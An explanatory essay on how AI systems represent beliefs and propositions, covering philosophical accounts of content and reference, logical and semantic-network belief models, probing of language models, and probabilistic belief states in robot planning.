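# How AI systems represent propositions, and what ties their beliefs to things in the world

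## Beliefs, propositions and the things they are about

To believe something is to take it to be true. A belief has a content, which is true or false and is usually about something, such as a key, a city or a person. AI researchers have long built machines with states that function in some ways like beliefs. The oldest of these states are logical formulas in a database. Robots that must act under uncertainty store probabilities instead. The closest thing to a belief in the neural networks behind today's chatbots is a pattern of numbers that no programmer wrote. Philosophers of language and mind have long asked whether such states have contents in the way human beliefs do, and what makes a content about one object and not another. Much of the vocabulary for discussing these questions comes from their work.

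One example illustrates most of that vocabulary. Someone tells a machine, "The key is in the chest." The machine stores or computes something as a result, and later, when a person asks for the key, it opens the chest. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used a key and a chest when they looked for facts of this kind in the internal numbers of two language models, but the example applies to other machines too.

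### Vehicle, content and referent

The *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that carries the information. In a database it may be the formula contains(chest, key), in a robot that uses probabilities it may be the number 0.95 in a table, and in a neural network it may be several thousand numbers in one layer. The *content* is what the vehicle represents about the world, in this case that the key is in the chest. Very different vehicles can have the same content. A vehicle's content can also depend on the machine it is in. For example, the same string of bits can stand for a number in one program and a letter in another.

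People who work on neural networks often use the word "representation" for any pattern of internal activity. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers reserves the word for items that stand for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. The stricter use is relevant here because a pattern that stands for nothing cannot be true or false.

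The *referents* in the example are a particular key, a particular chest and the relation of containing. Suppose two identical robots stand in two identical rooms and hear the same sentence. Their vehicles may match bit for bit, yet each robot's record is about the key in its own room. If someone then takes the key out of the second chest, only the second robot's record becomes false. A complete description of a machine's insides may therefore leave open what its states are about, which is the central claim of externalism.

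A content's *truth condition* is how the world must be for the content to be true. For "The key is in the chest", the key must be inside the chest at the time in question. Moving the key out of the chest changes whether the world meets the condition, but not the condition itself. The words alone do not always determine the condition. "The key is in the chest" doesn't specify a time or which chest is meant, so both depend on the context. Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, gives the example of "I'm hungry", which two speakers can utter with the same linguistic meaning while each makes a claim about a different person. A chatbot faces the same problem whenever a user types "I have the key". If it copied those words into its own records unchanged, it would record the wrong party as having the key.

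For reasons like these, philosophers distinguish a sentence from a *proposition*, which is what a person says with a declarative sentence and what anyone who accepts the sentence believes. "The key is in the chest" and "La clé est dans le coffre" express the same proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a sentence is true or false only because the proposition it expresses is true or false. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought propositions were obscure and wanted to use only sentences instead, but Crawford reports that neither his criticism nor his replacement won wide acceptance.

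### Attitudes to a proposition

A machine can represent a proposition without believing it. It might represent that the key is in the chest because it believes the key is there, because its task is to put the key there, or because it is working out what would follow if the key were there. Believing, wanting and supposing are *propositional attitudes*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the proposition.

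Belief and desire differ in what counts as a failure. If the robot believes that the key is in the chest and the chest is empty, the robot has made a mistake. If it only wants the key to be there, its desire is unsatisfied, but it has made no mistake. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire is not at fault when the world fails to match it. A supposition can also be false without anyone having made a mistake. A common metaphor puts the propositions a subject believes in a "belief box". A representation is in the box if the subject draws on it in reasoning and relies on it in action.

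Chalmers gives a practical reason to care about both the proposition and the attitude. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. A system that represents a war might believe that the war has happened or might have the war as its goal. Because some readers will object to applying the words "belief" and "desire" to machines, Chalmers uses what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. On his account, even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

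Belief also comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A robot with credence 0.75 that the key is in the chest treats the key as three times as likely to be there as not. On the standard betting interpretation, the robot should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the key is there and nothing otherwise.

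At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. A person asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Such a belief is *dispositional*, and it becomes *occurrent* when it comes to mind and plays a part in thinking. If robots have beliefs at all, a robot that learned about the key yesterday and is washing windows today has only a dispositional belief about the key until somebody asks for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would assent to at once because they follow easily from things the person believes. For example, the robot needs no separate record that the key is not on the roof if that follows easily from what it believes about where the key is.

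### Sense, and three accounts of a proposition

The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both names have the same referent, the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" reports an astronomical discovery. But if a name contributed only its referent to the meaning of a sentence, the two sentences would mean the same thing. The German logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, concluded that a name also has a *sense*, which is the way it presents its referent, for instance as the bright object that appears in the evening.

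A machine can have two records of one thing without registering that they are about the same thing, much as early astronomers did not know that the morning star and the evening star were one planet. A robot may keep one record for the key that Ana dropped and another for the key in the chest, when there is only one key. If someone asks for Ana's key, the robot searches the floor, although its other record gives the right location. For the same reason, replacing a name after "believes that" with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. A position in a sentence where this can happen is called an opaque context.

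The puzzle about the two names is one reason philosophers disagree about what a proposition is. On the account that descends from Frege, a proposition is a structure of senses, which most authors now call concepts. The proposition that the chest contains the key, for example, is made up of a way of thinking of the key, a way of thinking of the chest, and a concept of containing. This account can explain how a person believes something of Hesperus and not of Phosphorus, but it may draw too many distinctions. A person can believe that lawyers are wealthy and doubt that attorneys are, so on this account two sentences that look like synonyms express different propositions. Crawford adds that every attempt to say what a sense is has drawn powerful criticism.

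Bertrand Russell's account puts the things themselves into the proposition. The example becomes ⟨⟨chest, key⟩, contains⟩, with the actual chest and the actual key as parts. The order matters because ⟨⟨key, chest⟩, contains⟩ would put the chest inside the key. The parts are now familiar objects and relations, but the account has difficulty with belief. On this account, "George Eliot is a novelist" and "Mary Ann Evans is a novelist" express the same proposition, because George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans, so nobody could believe one without believing the other. Russell's followers have replies, and the debate remains open. The account must also explain how a chest, a key and a relation form something true or false, when a list of them is neither, a problem Russell struggled with for decades. Neural networks face an engineering version of this problem, because a network must record that the key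 is in the chest, not only that a key, a chest and containing are present in its input.

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On the possible-worlds account, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, and it has no parts. Li and colleagues use a small-scale version of this idea. They call a complete specification of every object's properties and relations a situation, and a set of situations an information state. Suppose we don't know whether the key is in the chest, whether an apple is in the chest or whether the door of the room is locked. That makes 2³ = 8 situations. "The key is in the chest" leaves four of them. "The only thing in the chest is a key" leaves two, and in both the apple is somewhere else, although the sentence does not mention an apple. The door is locked in one and unlocked in the other, so the proposition that the door is locked has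 the value unknown.

Sets of worlds are too coarse to represent beliefs. The proposition that the key is in the chest is the same set as the proposition that the key is in the chest and 5 + 5 = 10, because 5 + 5 = 10 in every world. By the same reasoning, in Crawford's example, anyone who believes that 5 + 5 = 10 would also have to believe that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel proved only in 1931.

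Crawford thinks the accounts are best treated as rival ways of modelling propositions, not as claims about what propositions are, partly because nothing settles whether the proposition that Maggie is cooking would be the pair ⟨Maggie, cooking⟩ or ⟨cooking, Maggie⟩. The modelling view is also more convenient for machines. Logical formulas resemble the structured accounts, with a symbol for each part, while a probability distribution over states resembles a set of worlds with a number for each world.

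### Language models, probes and interventions

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The key is in the", a good model gives "chest" a fair probability if a chest has come up earlier, and gives "although" almost none. A chatbot writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetical steps with billions of adjustable constants called *weights*. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them little by little over an enormous body of text so that the predictions improve. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

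*Activations* are the numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which give each token its own list of numbers, or vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output, partly by combining information from different tokens, and adds it to the vector at each position. This running sum is the *residual stream*. The vector at the word "chest" can therefore carry information about the key. The model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position. Chalmers estimates that the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, has over 10,000 numbers per token; the exact figure is proprietary.

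Chalmers pairs occurrent attitudes with activations and dispositional attitudes with weights. The pairing suits *Paris is the capital of France*, which a model learns in training and can use in any conversation. It suits the location of the key less well. Reading about the key in a conversation does not change the model's weights, and the information lasts only as long as the text, or stored activations from it, remains available. While the conversation is about something else, the model can use the key's location but is not using it, as with a dispositional belief, although no weight encodes it.

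People can't interpret ten thousand numbers per token by reading them, so researchers use *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from activations. Li and colleagues ran two language models, BART and T5, on transcripts from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games that also supplies the correct answer about every object. For a proposition such as contains(chest, key), the probe received the average of the activations at the words for the objects, together with the model's encoding of the proposition in plain English, and classified the proposition as true, false or unknown. It classified every proposition about a given object or pair of objects correctly in 95.2% of cases with BART and 96.9% with T5.

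Those percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are. A probe of a network with random weights still scored 74.5%, and a baseline with no language model scored 81.8%, presumably because many of the answers, such as whether a chest is edible, are easy to guess. The gap is wider when every proposition about the whole game state must be right. On that test, the probe scored 48.7% with BART and 53.8% with T5, compared with 11.3% with random weights and under 2% with no language model.

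Even a good probe score shows only that the activations carry the information, not that the model uses it. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age that the tree doesn't use. Researchers test for use with *interventions*, in which they deliberately change activations or weights and observe how the system's behavior changes. Suppose they replace activations from which a probe decodes "the key is in the chest" with activations from which it decodes "the chest is empty". If the model then stops producing sentences in which someone takes the key out of the chest, its output depended on that state. Li and colleagues report that manipulating the states they found had predictable effects on the text.

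Researchers can change a model's behavior by intervening on its internal activity without identifying any proposition it represents. When researchers amplified the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began, in Chalmers's description, to talk obsessively about the bridge. This is good evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge, but it shows very little about what, if anything, the model believes about it.

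Suppose, though, that a probe does find the proposition about the key in some machine, and that an intervention confirms that the machine uses it. Four questions remain:

1. What structure does the content have? The state might have separable parts for the key, the chest and the relation between them, or it might only rule out some of the ways the room could be.
2. What fixes the referent? Something has to make the state about this key and not about its twin in the next room, if it is about any key at all.
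3. What makes the state a belief, when the same proposition could just as well be a goal, a supposition or an echo of the last thing somebody typed?
4. Is a belief of this kind a judgement, an act of taking the proposition to be true, or does the machine only carry information that steers its behaviour?

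## Beliefs written as logical formulas

The oldest way to give a machine beliefs is to write them as formulas and store them in a database. A small program might hold these:

- In(key, chest)
- In(chest, cellar)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z ((In(x, y) ∧ In(y, z)) → In(x, z))

The last line is the general rule that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. The program can substitute names for the variables and derive In(key, cellar). It can then answer "in the cellar" when someone asks where the key is, although nobody entered that fact.

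An *interpretation function* connects these symbols with the world. It assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each one-place predicate, such as Locked, and a set of ordered pairs to each two-place predicate, such as In. Suppose "key" is assigned a certain brass key, "chest" a certain oak chest, and In the set of all pairs whose first member is inside the second. Then In(key, chest) is true if and only if the pair ⟨brass key, oak chest⟩ belongs to that set, which means the key is inside the chest. A few further rules cover complex formulas. For instance, ¬A is true when A is not, and A ∧ B is true when A and B both are. Together with these rules, a short list of assignments gives a truth condition to every formula the program could write.

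According to Reichgelt's survey of AI research on reasoning about knowledge and belief, one of the main arguments for using logic is that it determines what representations mean independently of the program that draws inferences from them. A programmer can therefore check whether a rule of inference ever leads from true formulas to a false one, which would make no sense if a formula meant only whatever the program did with it.

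### The designer chooses the interpretation

The interpretation function is not part of the program. Someone could instead assign the number 3 to "key", 7 to "chest" and 9 to "cellar", and read In as "is less than". All three formulas would still be true, and the derivation would still be correct, because 3 is less than 9. The program would go through the same steps. The English names help people read the code, but replacing "key" with "G47" throughout would not change the program's inferences.

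More formulas would rule out some of the unwanted readings. If the programmer adds that a coin is also in the chest, that the coin is not the key, and that neither is inside the other, "less than" no longer works, because one of any two different whole numbers is smaller. But no list of formulas leaves only one interpretation. Given any interpretation that makes them all true, replacing each object with a different one and adjusting the sets to match leaves every formula's truth value unchanged. "Key" names the brass key because of the designer's decision, or perhaps because of some connection between the program and the key. The question of how symbols could have meanings without an outside interpreter is known as the symbol grounding problem.

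### Mike's telephone number

A program that deals with people needs formulas about what they know and believe. To telephone someone, for example, it may have to work out who knows the number. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, showed that ordinary logic goes wrong at this point. In *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (1979), he used this example:

1. Pat knows Mike's telephone number.
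2. Mary's telephone number is the same as Mike's.
3. Therefore, Pat knows Mary's telephone number.

If Mike and Mary share a telephone but Pat has no idea that they do, Pat may know Mike's number without knowing Mary's. Yet a program that stores the facts as know(pat, telephone(mike)) and telephone(mary) = telephone(mike) will conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, because standard logic lets equals replace equals. "Knows" is said to create an *opaque* context because this substitution can turn a true statement into a false one. The substitution is safe with "dialled", which creates a *transparent* context, since if Pat dialled Mike's number, Pat also dialled Mary's.

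Quine's solution was to forbid the replacement of equals by equals in opaque contexts. McCarthy left the logic alone and changed what the terms stand for. He used Frege's idea that a phrase after "knows" stands for its sense, and gave concepts their own terms, which begin with a capital letter:

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| mike | Mike himself |
| Mike | the concept of Mike |
| telephone mike | Mike's telephone number |
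| Telephone Mike | the concept of Mike's telephone number |

The function denot maps each concept to the object it denotes, so denot Mike = mike. The fact that Pat knows Mike's telephone number is written true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike), which relates Pat to a concept of the number. The fact that Mary has the same number as Mike is written denot Telephone Mary = denot Telephone Mike. This equation does not imply that Telephone Mary and Telephone Mike are the same concept, so the program cannot use it to substitute one for the other inside Know. It can substitute Mary's number for Mike's in a statement about dialling, because dialling is a relation to the number itself. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, the program needs the further premise that Pat knows the two numbers are equal, together with suitable axioms about knowledge.

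The method also handles names of things that do not exist. An ordinary interpretation function must assign some object to "Pegasus". McCarthy's system can replace the function denot with a relation that need not link every concept to an object, so a program can record that Pegasus is a horse without implying that Pegasus exists.

McCarthy proposed that Pat knows Mike's telephone number if Pat knows that it equals some standard concept, such as the digits 333-3333. Knowing only that Mike's number is Mike's number is not enough, since everyone who has heard of Mike knows that and it doesn't help them call him. McCarthy admitted that he had no obvious counterpart for knowing a person, and in a version of the paper from 2000 he still suspected that this would require new methods.

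McCarthy wanted a notation in which a program could reason about who knows what. He did not say what a concept is, and acknowledged that this would make some readers nervous. In an appendix, he gave axioms from which a program can prove, in about fifteen steps, that if Pat knows Mike's phone number and wants Joe to know it, Joe will know it. He did not think that people reason this way or that programs should. He thought a program should store the general fact that telling people things informs them, and use that fact when its goal is to inform somebody.

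### Networks whose nodes are concepts

McCarthy's formulas have terms for objects and terms for concepts, but Maida and Shapiro (1982), in *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, argued that a model of a mind needs only concepts. They worked with SNePS, the Semantic Network Processing System, which stores information as nodes joined by labelled arrows. Each node represents one concept or proposition, and no two nodes represent the same one. The network therefore has one node for the morning star and another for the evening star, but none for the planet itself. A separate node represents the proposition that both are concepts of the same object.

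If the system merged its nodes for the morning star and the evening star once it learned that they are the same planet, it could not record that John didn't know this. "John didn't know that the morning star is the evening star" would become indistinguishable from "John didn't know that the morning star is the morning star."

McCarthy's logic uses special arrangements to prevent wrong substitutions. In a SNePS network, every context is opaque by default because distinct nodes are never equal, and a fact carries from one node to another only by a special rule. In Maida and Shapiro's version of the telephone problem, Pat knows Mike's number, Ed dials it, and Tony correctly believes that it is the same as Mary's. The system should conclude that Ed dials Mary's number but not that Pat knows it. It should not conclude that Tony knows either number, but if someone later adds that he knows one,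 it should infer that he knows the other.

A slide titled *McCarthy's Telephone Number Problem* gives the rule for dialling in SNePS notation. It says that if R is a transparent relation, a bears R to x, and x and y stand for the same object, then a bears R to y. The programmer declares that dialling is transparent but doesn't declare that knowing is.

The number of nodes depends on the order in which information arrives. Sir Walter Scott published the novel *Waverley* anonymously, and King George IV wondered whether Scott was its author. A model of the king's beliefs needs one node for Scott and another for the author of *Waverley*. A model of the beliefs of someone who first hears of the book from the sentence "Scott wrote *Waverley*" needs only the node for Scott.

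Maida and Shapiro also faced the objection that a network of pure concepts has no connection with the outside world. They replied that a robot's camera could activate a particular node whenever a particular object is in view, and that other nodes could control its arms. These links would give some nodes referents, but Maida and Shapiro regarded the referents only as examples of the concepts and held that a node's significance depends on its connections to the rest of the network. A drawback of this view is that each new fact changes the meaning of many old nodes. The system also infers too much about other minds. Once it records that Pat knows a certain number, it infers that Pat knows everything else it has recorded about that number, apart from facts about which concepts share an object. Maida and Shapiro acknowledged that such inferences can be wrong and suggested that people might make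 the same mistakes.

### Keeping another person's belief apart from the facts

A system that represents John's belief that Lucy is rich must represent the proposition that Lucy is rich without believing it. In Maida and Shapiro's networks, a proposition node counts as one of the system's own beliefs if no other proposition contains it or if it carries a special tag. The node for "Lucy is rich" is inside the node for John's belief and has no tag, so the system neither believes nor disbelieves it.

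Shapiro and Rapaport (1986), in *SNePS Considered as a Fully Intensional Propositional Semantic Network*, demonstrated this with a program called CASSIE. They typed in that young Lucy petted a yellow dog, that Lucy was sweet, and later that John believed that Lucy was rich. When they asked "Who is rich?", the program answered that it didn't know, but when they asked who was sweet, it answered that young Lucy was. It had created a separate node for the Lucy in John's belief, since she might be a different person. When they added that John believed Lucy was old, the program attached this to that separate node and described her as "rich Lucy", but only when reporting John's beliefs.

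Shapiro and Rapaport distinguished a node's meaning within the system, which comes from its links to other nodes, from its meaning for users, which comes from the English words attached to it. On their view, a network without the words would still display the structure of CASSIE's mind. Reading it would be much like reading formulas full of names like G47.

A language model has no node or tag that its designers have set aside for other people's beliefs, so researchers have to test how well it keeps them separate. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They used KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions covering 13 tasks about knowledge, belief and truth. The researchers made the questions by inserting 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half false, into the tasks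 (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*).

One task asks a model to confirm what the user believes. For instance, a user might write that he believes people use only a tenth of their brains, and then ask whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 98.2% of such questions correctly when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief, according to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

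The study also included questions about third parties' false beliefs, of the form "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?" The newer models answered 95% of these correctly, compared with 62.6% for the user's own false beliefs. For the older models the figures were 79% and 52.5%. The models can therefore probably represent a false proposition as somebody's belief, since otherwise they should do about as badly with James as with the user. A more plausible explanation for the gap is that developers train chatbots to correct users' misconceptions, and this training interferes when a user only wants to know what he has just said. The study does not establish this. Its figures may also be out of date for current models, since GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and R1 from January 2025.

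### Beliefs about a particular object

CASSIE always left open whether the Lucy in John's beliefs was the Lucy in its own. This is a safe reading of "John believes that Lucy is rich", but often not the one a speaker intends. The speaker may mean that John believes a particular person, Lucy, to be rich, however he thinks of her. Philosophers call a belief read this way *de re* (about the thing), and a belief reported under the believer's own description *de dicto* (about what is said).

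McCarthy's notation can express both. When he wrote, astronomers counted nine planets, which the seventeenth-century astronomer Johannes Kepler could not have known. Nine is a composite number (it is 3 × 3), and Kepler knew that. So there is a number that Kepler knew to be composite, and it is the number of planets, but Kepler didn't know that the number of planets is composite. McCarthy wrote the truth about Kepler as follows:

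Knew(Kepler, Composite Concept1 denot Number Planets)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the concept of the number of planets. The function denot maps this concept to the number nine, and Concept1 maps nine to its standard concept. The proposition Kepler knows therefore contains the standard concept of nine, not the concept of the number of planets.

This works for numbers because they have standard concepts, which people lack. In an example of Quine's, Ralph sees Bernard J. Ortcutt skulking and concludes that the man is a spy. Ralph also sees him on the beach, doesn't recognize him, and believes that the man there is not a spy. McCarthy recorded two concepts, P1 for the man skulking and P2 for the man on the beach, with denot P1 = denot P2 = ortcutt. Ralph believes Isspy P1 and believes Not Isspy P2. McCarthy could make it true that Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he is a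 spy by choosing a function that leads from Ortcutt to P1. He could instead require that Ralph hold the belief under all his concepts of Ortcutt, in which case Ralph neither believes him to be a spy nor believes him not to be one. McCarthy conceded that this was tenuous as an analysis of the English sentence, but thought it enough to predict what Ralph would do. The two separate records are better for prediction than either single verdict on Ortcutt, though, because Ralph may call the police about the man he saw skulking and say good morning to the man on the beach.

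Not every concept of Ortcutt is enough for a belief about him. David Kaplan pointed out in 1969 that if no two spies are equally short, anyone can work out that the shortest spy is a spy. If the shortest spy happens to be Ortcutt, Ralph can reach this conclusion without suspecting Ortcutt of anything. Kaplan therefore required, among other things, that the believer's way of thinking of the object come from the object itself, as a memory of seeing someone does. A robot that stores "whoever took the key has the key" is in Ralph's position. It has a true formula about the thief but can't use it to work out whom to follow. Some language models show a related weakness when they can answer a question about a person under one name but not under another.

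### Beliefs about oneself

The philosopher John Perry argued in 1979 that some beliefs cannot be fully captured as beliefs under a description or as beliefs about an object. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit. Perry eventually realized that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to fix it.

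Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. This belief was true and about him, but it didn't make him look in his cart. A better description would not have helped. If he had believed that John Perry, or the only bearded philosopher in the store, was making a mess, he would also have needed to believe "I am that person". A belief about the right object isn't enough either. Perry imagined seeing himself in a mirror without recognizing himself. He could point to the man in the mirror and believe of that man that he was making a mess, but still go on pushing his cart.

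The same problem arises in a database. Suppose robot 7 stores the formula Leaking(robot7) and is supposed to stop when it leaks. Unless the program connects the name "robot7" to the robot's own motors, the robot will keep driving and perhaps call a mechanic. A designer can solve this by reserving the name "me" and adding a rule that Leaking(me) switches off the motors. But then the interpretation function can no longer assign each name a single fixed object, because "me" must stand for robot 7 in robot 7's database and for robot 8 in robot 8's, just as "I" stands for whoever is speaking.

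Perry distinguished the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which explains why they all check their carts, but each believes something different. David Lewis argued in the same year that someone can know everything about the world and still not know who he is in it. He imagined two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. Each knows every fact about the world they live in but not which of the two gods he is.

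Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever replied in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that Perry had found only another case of opacity. A man who wants to meet Clark Kent and sees Superman will also fail to act until he learns that they are the same person, and nobody concludes that beliefs about Superman are of a special kind. They are right that not knowing an identity can block action in both cases, and they have a point about machines, since a thermostat can switch on the heating without representing itself. But robot 7 received its information under a name that anyone could use, and it can act on that information only if something in the robot marks the name as its own. Its designer has to provide that link whether or not beliefs about oneself are a special kind of belief.

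### Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described an agent by the possible worlds that its beliefs leave open, rather than representing each belief by its own formula or node. In his definition, an agent believes φ in a world w if and only if φ is true in every world compatible with what the agent believes in w. Logicians call these worlds *accessible* from w.

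This definition solves the telephone problem. In every world accessible to Pat, Mike's number is 333-3333, so Pat knows it. Mary's number is 333-3333 in only some of these worlds, so Pat doesn't know Mary's, even though the two numbers are the same in the actual world. The definition also covers beliefs about beliefs. John thinks that Ana believes whatever is true in every world accessible to Ana from the worlds accessible to John. Possible worlds also make it easy to show that somebody does not know something. McCarthy, who reluctantly introduced them into his own system, credited Christopher Goad with a method that proves someone doesn't know a sentence by proving that the sentence is false in some possible world.

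The disadvantage is that agents on this definition are perfect logicians. Suppose that an agent believes φ₁, …, φₙ and that these sentences together entail ψ:

1. By the definition of belief, φ₁, …, φₙ are all true in every accessible world.
2. By the definition of entailment, ψ is true in every world in which φ₁, …, φₙ are all true.
3. So ψ is true in every accessible world.
4. By the definition of belief, the agent believes ψ.

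The argument works for any number of sentences, including none, so the agent also believes every logical truth. If the agent's beliefs contradict each other, no world is accessible, and the agent believes every sentence. Philosophers call the assumption that agents believe all the consequences of their beliefs *logical omniscience*.

Two atomic sentences are enough to show the problem. Let K be "The key is in the chest" and D be "The door is locked". There are four possible worlds:

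| World | K | D | If K, then D | If not D, then not K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true | true | true |
| w₂ | true | false | false | false |
| w₃ | false | true | true | true |
| w₄ | false | false | true | true |

The last two columns are the same. "If the key is in the chest, the door is locked" and "If the door is not locked, the key is not in the chest" are true in exactly the worlds w₁, w₃ and w₄. An agent who believes one therefore believes the other, and in the model they are one belief. With longer sentences, a person may take hours to discover such an equivalence. If the agent also learns K, this rules out w₃ and w₄, leaving only w₁. The door is locked in w₁, so the agent believes D without performing any inference.

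People do not know everything that follows from what they know. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) give two questions that most people can answer only after some reflection: whether 97 is a prime number, and whether the full names of Lincoln's and Kennedy's assassins are equally long (both have fifteen letters). People who work out the answers say that they know them now, not that they knew them all along. Hintikka considered reading his definition of knowledge as describing what follows from an agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, but he did not favour that reading.

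The same difficulty arises in McCarthy's notation for concepts, where a designer must decide whether Not Not Q is the same proposition as Q or only has the same truth value. McCarthy doubted that either linguistic usage or usefulness in AI would settle the choice.

### Explicit belief and limited deduction

In 1984, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed that a system should distinguish explicit from implicit belief. An *explicit* belief is something the agent actively holds true, and an *implicit* belief is anything that follows from the explicit ones. Implicit belief fits Hintikka's definition and is logically omniscient. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced worlds with situations, which may support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, neither or both. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation in a certain set supports its truth.

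A model that includes situations supporting neither the truth nor the falsity of some sentences can distinguish some beliefs that are equivalent in a possible-worlds model. For example, a situation may support K, "the key is in the chest", but neither the truth nor the falsity of D, "the door is locked". It then doesn't support "K, and either D or not D", so an agent can explicitly believe K without believing the longer sentence. An agent can also explicitly believe K and "If K, then D" without believing D. This requires a situation that supports both the truth and the falsity of K. Such a situation supports the conditional because it supports the falsity of K, and it needn't support D.

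Besides being more realistic, Levesque's logic lets a program quickly check whether one explicit belief follows from others, provided the formulas have a certain standard form. The corresponding check in ordinary logic can take an impractically long time. But his agents still draw every inference that remains valid. The two conditionals in the table still count as a single belief, because any situation that supports one supports the other. The logic also explains failed inferences oddly. It implies that people who believe K and "If K, then D" but not D leave open that the key is both in the chest and outside it, when they may just not have put the two beliefs together.

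Kurt Konolige, an American AI researcher, based his *deduction model* of the mid-1980s on the formulas themselves. An agent in this model has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes everything it can derive from them. The rules may be incomplete. Suppose an agent's base set contains K and "If K, then D", and its only rule is that A and "If A, then B" together yield B. The agent believes D, but it does not believe "If not D, then not K", because it has no rule for deriving "If not B, then not A" from "If A, then B". The two conditionals in the table are therefore different beliefs in this model. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* classes this approach as syntactic and Levesque's as semantic. On syntactic approaches, an agent can fail to draw a conclusion simply because the model does not include that particular sentence among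 its beliefs.

Konolige's model makes belief depend on wording. An agent may believe contains(chest, key) without believing In(key, chest), although both have the same truth condition, unless the designer adds a rule that connects them. To predict what another agent believes, a program needs that agent's stored sentences and rules, and nobody knows either for human beings. The model also doesn't remove omniscience entirely, since an agent believes everything its rules can derive, however many steps that takes. If the rules include ordinary division, the agent believes that 97 is prime before it has divided anything. If the designer gives it a complete set of logical rules, it believes all the logical consequences of its stored sentences, as Hintikka's agents do.

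## Beliefs as probabilities over states and objects

Hintikka's and Konolige's agents either believe that the key is in the chest or do not. A robot often needs degrees of belief, because its wheels slip and its camera makes errors. Researchers in probabilistic planning therefore give it a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world.

To choose actions well, a robot needs a record of how uncertain it is about its state. Storing only the most probable state would be simpler, but it would leave this out. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. The robot may do best to look for a sign before it does anything else, which would waste time if it already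 knew its floor.

### Updating a belief state

After the robot takes an action a and makes an observation o, it replaces its old belief state b with a new one, b′. The new probability of any state s′ is:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

- b(s) is the old probability of state s.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. Summing over all the old states gives the probability of s′ after the action but before the observation.
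- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o if the action has led to s′.
- Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the observation. Dividing by it makes the new numbers add up to 1.

The sum is a prediction, and the rest of the formula applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of states that made the observation likely. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The robot can see whether it is on square 3, the goal, but the other squares look the same. It is equally likely to start on any of those three, and it tries to move east, towards square 4. The move works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west. If a wall blocks its movement, the robot stays where it is.

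| Square | At the start | After moving east | After not seeing the goal | After a second move east, still no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.164 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.736 |

For example, the robot can reach square 2 only from square 1, so before the observation is counted, square 2 has probability 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.3. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3 and leaves a total of 0.667 for the other squares, so the probability of square 2 becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.667 = 0.45. If the robot's model is correct, it can then discard its record of what it did and saw, because the four current probabilities contain everything in that record that bears on where it is.

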